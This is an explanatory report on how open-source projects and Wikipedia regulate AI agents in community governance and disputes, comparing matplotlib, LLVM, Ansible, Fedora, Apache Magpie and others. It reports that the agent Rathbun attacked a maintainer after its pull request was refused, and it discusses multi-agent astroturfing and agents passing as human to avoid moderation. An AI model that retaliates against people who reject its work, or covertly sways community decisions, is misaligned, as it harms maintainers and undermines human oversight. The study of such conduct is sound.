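Wikipedia's editors have long dealt with people who bring in supporters from outside. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that they banned one of the site's founders for it. Sanger had proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, which mostly meant including more right-leaning perspectives. While editors were debating whether to make it an official project, he posted a link to the debate for his 91,000 followers on X. He wrote that there were many people on both sides. When a follower asked about joining, he hinted that editors might block him if he answered.

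The wording was fairly balanced, but people who follow a critic of Wikipedia are likely to agree with him. The editor who closed the discussion of Sanger's conduct found that he had canvassed off the site and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors also worried that he was encouraging people to expose users' identities. Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court" run by a mob, with no formal charges or separation between prosecutor and judge. He had some grounds to complain about the procedure, since editors banned him before the required 72 hours of discussion were over, then lifted the ban and reimposed it after the time was up. But an administrator had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

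Editors could act against Sanger without working out which participants he had sent, because his appeal was public. An operator with forty agents doesn't need to appeal publicly, so there may be no message to find.

Outsiders can also derail a decision without winning the argument. KDE, the community that makes the Plasma desktop for Linux, tried to write guidelines on AI in 2026 after a flood of poor machine-written code. *KDE and AI, and you, and me* (Nate, 2026) is an account by the developer who drafted them. The draft made clear that maintainers could ignore or close such submissions, and it was at first generally well received. Then people outside KDE discovered that its annual conference had accepted a talk proposing an "AI-native KDE", and the discussion became much more heated.

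When Nate posted a second draft, two people whom no KDE contributor knew began fighting in the comments about whether AI was moral, and one of them published the other's identity. KDE restricted the comments to its own developers and eventually banned both people. Another outsider set up a petition site called KDE for People. Wallen's *KDE for People Initiative Calls for AI Ban in Plasma* reports that the petition demanded a complete ban on generative AI in Plasma, including in code, artwork, translations and descriptions of changes. Many people signed, but Nate recognised only one of the names. After the story spread to social media and the press, KDE withdrew the draft.

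Nate's summary is that people who disapproved of AI had stopped KDE from restricting it. Nate wrote the draft and so is not neutral, and some of the signatories may have been Plasma users with a real interest in how it is made. Still, a few strangers and a petition were enough to halt a policy that KDE's own developers had mostly welcomed, and nothing suggests that any of the strangers were agents. With agents, such an intervention could take less effort and continue after people had lost interest.

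People on many forums, unlike KDE's contributors, don't know who belongs to the community, so sudden support for one side is hard to interpret. In computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026), an advice column of 17 November, a forum moderator describes removing a new member's post because AI seemed to have written it. The member protested, and several new accounts soon posted in support. The moderator believed these accounts were bots.

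This is the closest thing to a report of many agents joining a governance dispute, but it is only an anecdote. The moderator and the forum are anonymous, and nobody has checked the story. The accounts could have belonged to agents, to the member or to friends the member had asked for help. The column advises the moderator to publish a rule against bots and multiple accounts, delete the accounts that seem to break it, and let anyone deleted by mistake get in touch. This is sensible for a private forum, where a real person deleted by mistake only has to send an email. It would be riskier during a vote on the moderator's own conduct, when deleting the new accounts could also remove genuine critics.

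## Rules that maintainers and editors have written for agents

Most communities that have rules for agents wrote them very recently. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found rules on contributors' use of AI in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added the rules of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281 policies. They also searched more widely for files devoted entirely to AI policy, and 84 of the 92 they found dated from 2026. The search relied on file names and keywords, so it probably missed some rules that projects keep on their own websites.

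Of these 281 policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it. Fewer than half mention communication, but those that do are much stricter about it: 78 forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews, while 41 permit or encourage it. A project that accepts AI-written code may therefore still forbid agents from posting arguments in its discussions.

How useful a policy is to an agent in a governance dispute depends partly on the reasons behind it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* sorts the policies of 67 projects and communities into three approaches. Fourteen of these groups exclude AI output because they think review can't deal with its risks, such as unclear copyright. Forty accept it under conditions, usually disclosure and a human who answers for the work. The other 13 hold all work to the same standard, whatever tools produced it. (The researchers found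 many of the cases by following links from one policy to another, so the counts don't show how common each approach is.) A single standard is sensible for code, because a maintainer can test a patch without knowing who wrote it. It doesn't help with votes or objections, because they count only if the person behind them has standing.

### Submitting work

Matplotlib, whose maintainers had to deal with the agent Rathbun, has one of the strictest rules. Its *Contributing guide* lets people use AI to understand the code, look for solutions, and translate or proofread what they write. It prohibits bots and agents from interacting with the project directly, including by opening issues and pull requests. It also tells people not to take on problems they couldn't solve without AI.

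LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, lets contributors use any tool as long as they read and review the output before asking anyone else to. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example. The project has made one exception, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain build files, after somebody proposed it publicly and the project council approved it. An operator who wants an exception could follow that precedent.

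Ansible, which makes software for managing computers automatically, has a softer rule. Its maintainers may accept an autonomous contribution or reject it without giving a reason. Anyone who authorises an AI tool's actions is accountable for them. Ansible also asks its maintainers to review and authorise what their own automated tools do.

Wikipedia's rules on articles became stricter in two steps. Willison (2025) quotes a guideline of 24 November 2025 that told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with one that prohibits using models to write or rewrite any article content. Editors can still have a model copyedit their own writing, or help with a translation if they know the source language well enough to check it. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the change followed months of heated debate,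 during which reports about language models overwhelmed editors.

Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2, while *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion involving more than 40 editors. These accounts could both be right, since a 40 to 2 vote would involve 42 editors. The exact count matters less on Wikipedia than it would in an election.

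### Speaking in discussions

The March guideline covers articles, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may argue on a talk page. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) quotes a separate Wikipedia rule that does. Editors may strike out or collapse comments, nominations and opening statements that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by a language model. They can also close a discussion if the person who opened it won't put the ideas in their own words, and reopen it once that person does. This is a good remedy because, unlike an unattended agent, someone who relied too heavily on a chatbot can fix the problem in a few minutes.

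Wikipedia's page on large language models strongly discourages people from using a model to write their comments without disclosing it, and allows editors to hide comments that are obviously generated. This gives agents a reason to pass as human, because an agent that discloses what it is makes its comments easy to hide, while one that passes for a person may avoid this. Wikipedia's requirement that bots get approval partly addresses the problem, since it applies however human an agent sounds, but editors still have to notice the agent first.

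The software projects rely less on how a comment reads. Matplotlib's prohibition includes comments on GitHub and on its Discourse forum. LLVM's policy covers comments on pull requests and formal proposals (RFCs). LLVM adopted the policy through an RFC, after its project council found broad support and concluded that supporters had made enough effort to address opposing views. An agent that posted its own opinions in a similar debate would now break the policy, whichever side it took. Ansible's policy extends to its forum, chat channels and GitHub discussions, but its maintainers can decide to tolerate an agent.

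Few of these texts mention voting. Matplotlib's ban on agents "directly interacting with the project" would presumably cover voting in a poll. It is less clear whether a vote counts as a "contribution" under Ansible's policy. *AI usage* (2026), a set of rules for a project on the Chromium code-hosting site, avoids this ambiguity by defining a contribution as any interaction that others can observe, and it prohibits fully autonomous contributions.

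Rules on speech also have to cover people who use AI to write in a second language. Matplotlib accepts translation and proofreading but asks people to stay close to their original wording. LLVM recommends that contributors write the descriptions of their changes themselves, using translation or copyediting tools if needed. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a thread on LLVM's forum, one contributor drew the line at pasting a reviewer's questions into a model and pasting its answers back. That line is easy to understand and would work equally well in an argument about leadership, because it allows people to get help with a reply but not to hand the whole exchange over to a model.

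### Judging people

Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, goes further than the other communities by restricting what its own members may use AI to decide. Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal* resulted from a year of discussion that began with a survey in the summer of 2024. To avoid "uncontrollable bias", the draft prohibited people from using AI to score or evaluate submissions on code of conduct matters, funding requests, conference talks and leadership positions. It made an exception for tasks such as spam filtering and note-taking.

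*AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) sets out the revised version that the council approved in October 2025. It prohibits using AI to evaluate "a person's standing within the community", and lists funding, leadership roles and conduct matters as examples. Fedora seems to use "standing" to mean a person's reputation and fitness for a role, which is broader than the right to be heard. The rule on judging contributions is looser. Reviewers may use AI for analysis and suggestions, as long as it isn't the sole or final judge of anything substantive or subjective. The policy makes no such allowance for judging people, so a conduct committee may not ask a model to assess a member.

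The approved version no longer mentions bias and gives no reason for this rule. That may make the rule last longer, because if bias were the only objection, somebody could argue for lifting the ban as soon as a model did well on a test of neutrality, as GPT-5.4 mini did on ordinary political questions. But "uncontrollable" was arguably the more important word in the draft. Committee members are biased too, but a community can question them, ask them to stand aside or vote them out, and it can't do any of this to a model. The company that makes the model may also change it without telling anyone.

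Dropping the reason makes borderline cases harder to decide. If the synthesizer forum adopted Fedora's rule during the argument about Petra, the agent could not recommend a ban or score the harm her replies had done. It could probably still look up her warnings in the log, because finding a record isn't evaluating her. It is less clear whether the agent could summarize her behaviour, since it would have to decide which posts were rude enough to include. Its operator might have called the summary note-taking, which the draft allowed, but the approved version no longer has that exception. A cautious agent would link to her whole record and leave the description to a person. Fedora's rule therefore limits even a neutral agent, at least when the dispute is about someone's conduct.

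The rule leaves other questions open. Read literally, it would bar a member from asking a chatbot which candidate deserves their vote, but nobody could tell if the member did. It also doesn't cover arguments that aren't about a particular person, such as whether a project should accept AI-written code. The only guidance for an agent in those arguments is Fedora's general principle that the contributor is always the author and fully accountable. That principle implies that the contributor is human, but it doesn't address agents separately.

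LLVM copied some of its policy's wording from Fedora's draft, and Ansible adapted its policy partly from Fedora's, but neither has a rule on evaluating people, as Fedora's does. The contributor to LLVM's thread who recommended Fedora's text as a starting point meant only "the subset" about contributions. Leaving out such a rule was reasonable for projects trying to cope with a flood of bad code, but their policies therefore don't address what an agent may do in a fight over leadership or conduct.

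The table compares how the five communities' texts apply to such a fight.

| Community | An agent comments on its own | AI helps to judge a person | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Not allowed | Not covered | Rejection, a ban or a report to GitHub |
| LLVM | Not allowed without human approval | Not covered | A standard reply, a warning label, then a locked thread |
| Ansible | Maintainers may reject it without a reason | Not covered | Rejection or a report by email |
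| Fedora | Not covered separately | Not allowed | A private report to the council |
| Wikipedia | Editors may hide it if it is obviously generated | Not covered | Striking, hiding or closing the discussion |

Fedora's rule on judging people is the only one that mentions governance directly. Wikipedia's rule on comments comes close, because it covers the formal discussions in which editors settle disputes. The rules at Matplotlib, LLVM and Ansible only imply how an agent should behave in a governance dispute. The implication is fairly clear at Matplotlib and LLVM, because a ban on all comments by agents includes comments on who should lead the project.

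### Agents draft, humans send

A community that wants agents' help but not their opinions could let them write and leave the sending to people. Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) sets out the most detailed version of this rule. Magpie is a project that builds agent tools for maintainers, who use them to sort pull requests, handle security reports and answer contributors. Its rule works as follows:

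1. The agent prepares a proposal, such as a label for a pull request, a comment or an email.
2. It shows the maintainer the finished text as readers will see it. A description of what it plans to post isn't enough.
3. The maintainer accepts or rejects each proposal individually.
4. The agent carries out an accepted change exactly as shown. If the change is a message, the agent saves it in the maintainer's drafts folder, and if it is a pull request, the agent opens the web page with the form filled in.
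5. The maintainer reads the message in their usual mail program or browser and presses Send.
6. A log records the time, the maintainer's identity, the proposal, the change, and which of the agent's instruction files led to it.

An agent can't treat silence as consent, for example by announcing that it will post in ten seconds unless somebody stops it. A maintainer can't approve a whole class of messages in advance, and Magpie's drafting tool must not have a command for sending. The only exception is for routine code changes, such as formatting and fixing broken links, which an agent may eventually merge without human approval. A project must first work with human approval for at least two release cycles and show that contributors are happier, not just that work is faster. The exception is off by default, and nothing on the list of permitted changes resembles a governance decision.

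The rule makes the sender spend time reading too. If 40 agents wrote enough comments to keep a volunteer on Petra's forum reading for twelve and a half hours, their operators would have to spend just as long reading the comments before posting them. Few people would bother, and those who did could answer questions about what they had sent.

But the rule works only if maintainers read carefully. Magpie lets a maintainer approve everything with one keystroke once the agent has displayed every item. Its example of poor supervision is an agent that handles 200 pull requests in ten minutes, which would give a maintainer three seconds to read each one. The rule also makes maintainers responsible for what they send, but it doesn't make them impartial, and one with a grudge can still send a partisan draft.

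Magpie's own software applies all six of its principles, and this rule draws on two of them. The project has not completed a public review, and it still plans to test the principles with at least three outside teams. Until it does, there is no evidence on how often people would change or discard a draft before sending it.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Magpie, is considering a shorter version for any project to use. Its *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* suggests rules to put in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for instructions before they work on a project. Under these rules, the agent must not post, merge or publish anything itself. If a task requires sending a message, the agent should write the text and explain that a person has to send it. This covers mailing lists, where many Apache projects make their decisions.

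Magpie requires approval before an agent applies a label, while the foundation's draft lets agents set labels and status tags freely. Letting agents label freely is harmless for most bug reports, but a label such as "off-topic" or "resolved" can end an argument, so Magpie's stricter rule is better in a governance dispute.

The foundation's reason is partly legal. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text meant to inform the public, unless a human has reviewed it and a named person takes editorial responsibility. The draft says that human approval must be genuine and that projects should delete any rule they won't enforce. It is still under review and isn't official guidance.

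### What an agent should do after a refusal

Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh followed a refusal, but the rules that communities have adopted mostly cover what maintainers should do after a refusal, not what the agent should do. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the policies of six organisations with several regulatory frameworks and found that none of them covered an agent that publishes attacks on a named person after a rejection. An ordinary code of conduct would usually cover an attack in a project's own threads, but it is harder to apply to posts on an agent's personal blog.

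The Amsterdam project, a small one, reacted by changing its code of conduct. *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* requires all participation to be "human-directed and accountable" and all contributions to come from identifiable people. An advantage of putting these rules in the code of conduct, rather than in a coding guide, is that they apply to how participants treat each other as well as to what they submit.

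Nesbitt (2026) wrote a much fuller set of rules as a mock internet standard. Much of it is satire, such as a ban on agents offering, unprompted, to rewrite a project in another language over a weekend. But most of the jokes describe real bad habits, and the rules for agents whose work is declined would work as an actual policy. Such an agent must not submit essentially the same contribution again, from the same account or another one. It must not research the maintainer who declined its work, call the decision discrimination or publish anything about the maintainer on any channel. For this last rule, Nesbitt cites Shambaugh's account of the attack. Another rule bars agents from using extra accounts to endorse their own work or pressure a maintainer.

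These rules still let an agent ask in the original thread whether a maintainer would reconsider, but they stop it from making some legitimate complaints. Rathbun could not have alleged unequal treatment or looked for the smaller speed-up that matplotlib had merged. That seems acceptable if the operator can make the complaint instead. Nesbitt already requires operators to answer reasonable questions about a contribution themselves, rather than paste the agent's reply, and to withdraw the contribution if they can't.

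guenp's *open-source-agent-policy*, a template on GitHub, consists of a policy for projects, a persona file and a behaviour guide for agents, and a manual for operators. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the text and guenp edited it by hand. The template cites personal attacks on maintainers as one reason for its rules. It includes a "rejection protocol", which operators should test before they use an agent on real projects. Such a test might have taken Rathbun's operator little effort, since it would only have required closing a few practice pull requests and seeing what the agent did.

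The persona file separates an agent's personality from the limits on its behaviour, and nothing in the personality section may override the limits. Rathbun's file mixed "Don't stand down" with a general rule against being an asshole, and left the agent to reconcile them. Separating personality from limits is a sensible improvement, but both sections are still text that a model reads, and nobody has published a test of whether agents put the limits first when somebody turns them down.

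Some projects address agents directly in their own files. Hora and colleagues quote a file from llama.cpp, software for running language models, that tells any agent without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. DSPy, another AI project, tells agents to have their users submit the work instead. The Apache Software Foundation's draft has a more general instruction that an agent should stop if it can't follow a rule, and name the rule instead of trying to work around it. In a governance dispute, members could then check a specific statement, and the operator would know what to fix.

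The rules for people also affect what an appeal can achieve. LLVM's maintainers answer a doubtful pull request with a standard message that asks for more justification, so the contributor can make the change smaller or show why it is useful. If that fails, moderators can lock the conversation. Ansible's maintainers don't have to give a reason, which saves volunteers' time but may leave an agent, or a person mistaken for one, with nothing to respond to.

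### Six organisations compared

Manita and Amari scored each organisation's policy from 0 to 5 on six subjects, for a maximum of 30. A policy gets 0 if it doesn't mention a subject, 3 if it has a mandatory rule, 4 if the rule also covers autonomous agents, and 5 if there is also a way to verify or enforce it. The organisations include OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software, and SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

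| | Disclosure | Responsibility | Human oversight | Licensing | Enforcement | Maintainers' workload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Matplotlib | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| SymPy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

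The totals are a poor guide to governance disputes because they include points for copyright licensing, which has little to do with who should run a project. Without those points, LLVM has 18 out of 25 and matplotlib 17, while OpenInfra drops to 14 and the Linux Foundation to 3. The two large foundations wrote their rules mostly to deal with legal risk, while projects such as matplotlib wrote theirs to protect the people who review contributions.

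Some of the scores are debatable, and Manita and Amari advise having independent researchers repeat the scoring. LLVM's 5 for oversight assumes its policy requires contributors to answer questions without going back to the AI. The current text is slightly weaker. It requires contributors to be able to answer questions and discourages them from passing feedback to a model. The zeros and low scores for workload are also specific to these six. Manita and Amari found no limits on how much anyone may submit, but Hora and colleagues found three policies elsewhere that cap pull requests.

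A policy on AI use can fail to account for agents, as SymPy's did. Its developers had complained about poor AI-generated pull requests since October 2025, and Jason Moore drafted a policy in January 2026. Less than a month later, the account behind Rathbun also submitted a pull request to SymPy. The developers realised that their new policy assumed a human was using the AI and would take responsibility. One wrote on the mailing list that with an agent "no human will be held accountable".

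The next day, Manita proposed an amendment that would have restricted autonomous agents and added a box to the pull request form for contributors to confirm that a human was involved. The proposal was closed on 9 March without being merged, and the issue Manita had opened about the gap was still unresolved in May. Manita's study evaluates a policy that Manita had tried to change, so Manita had an interest in finding a gap. But the gap is real, since SymPy's developers had pointed it out themselves. They still rejected the agent's pull request, so they may have felt that they could manage without a new rule.

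### How communities enforce the rules

Nesbitt concedes in the draft that there is no reliable way to recognise an agent, and that enforcing any of its rules therefore depends on operators admitting that they use one. Operators who are willing to admit it would probably behave well without the rules, so the draft mostly constrains people who "did not need constraining". This is a little too pessimistic, since Shambaugh recognised Rathbun as an agent from the account's own website, and Tom told Wikipedia's editors that it was an agent as soon as they flagged its work. A clear rule could also help operators who don't hide their agents but haven't thought about what the agents might do.

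A few projects have rules that don't require proof that an account is an agent. Vitest, a testing tool, labels a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to come from an agent, and closes it after three days unless a real person responds. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, permanently ban accounts for bot-like behaviour such as mass pull requests, whether or not a human runs them. Both rules would adapt well to governance discussions. For example, a moderator could ask a suspicious account a question and set its comments aside until somebody answered, without accusing anyone of being a machine.

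Across the 281 policies, Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. The most common was closing pull requests with little or no review (91), followed by banning or blocking users (39) and prohibiting autonomous agents (26). The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, have a harsher rule. They put people who submit bad AI work on a public list that blocks their future contributions and that other projects may use. In a leadership dispute, a maintainer might be tempted to add a critic to the list, and the critic would then have to clear their name in several communities at once.

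When written rules fail, some projects change where or how people can contribute. *To Ban or not to Ban?* describes how the maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders until GitHub offered better controls. The developers of the programming language Zig moved the project to another hosting site, where they expected fewer breaches of its rules because GitHub had been promoting AI features heavily. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports because the money encouraged people to invent problems. Each of these measures also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

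Rules about AI text can also lead to mistaken accusations. Quartz notes that Wikipedia's March guideline warns editors not to act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, an editor with 16 years on Wikipedia describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text. The editor filed complaints with the Arbitration Committee and the foundation that runs Wikipedia, without success so far. This is only the editor's account, but it shows how a rule about AI can itself start a dispute over who belongs in a community.

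The people who enforce these rules may also be parties to the dispute. At LLVM, maintainers decide whether a contribution is worth the time it takes to review. That works for code because they do the reviewing. But if they dismiss a complaint about themselves as AI-generated, the same power protects them from criticism. None of the five communities' texts requires an uninvolved person to decide such a case. Fedora's option to report privately to its council comes closest, but it would not help with a complaint about the council.

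### What is known about their effect

Nobody has measured whether these rules work. *To Ban or not to Ban?* analyses what projects have written, but doesn't test how consistently they enforce their rules or whether the rules achieve anything. Nobody knows how often people comply with disclosure rules. Hora and colleagues also leave open whether bans and restrictions reduce bad contributions or mainly discourage good ones. They found that maintainers had revised 51 percent of the policy files devoted to AI, often to close gaps or make the rules stricter, which suggests that many weren't satisfied with their first version.

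Within days, the agent Rathbun submitted code to both matplotlib, which had a rule against autonomous agents, and SymPy, which didn't. Both projects rejected its code. Matplotlib's rule gave Shambaugh a quick and defensible reason to close the pull request, but it didn't stop the agent from submitting code or attacking him. The agent later promised to read projects' policies before contributing, which suggests that it hadn't read matplotlib's properly. Comparing two cases can't show much about rules in general, and an agent instructed to check for a policy first might have behaved differently.

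An experiment could settle some of this without involving volunteers. Manita and Amari suggest releasing agents into test projects with policies of different strengths and measuring how often the agents misbehave and how much of the maintainers' time they take. To be useful for governance disputes, the test projects would need more than code to review, such as an election, a complaint about a maintainer and a proposal to ban AI. Researchers could have somebody turn each agent down and record whether it stops, appeals or starts a campaign.
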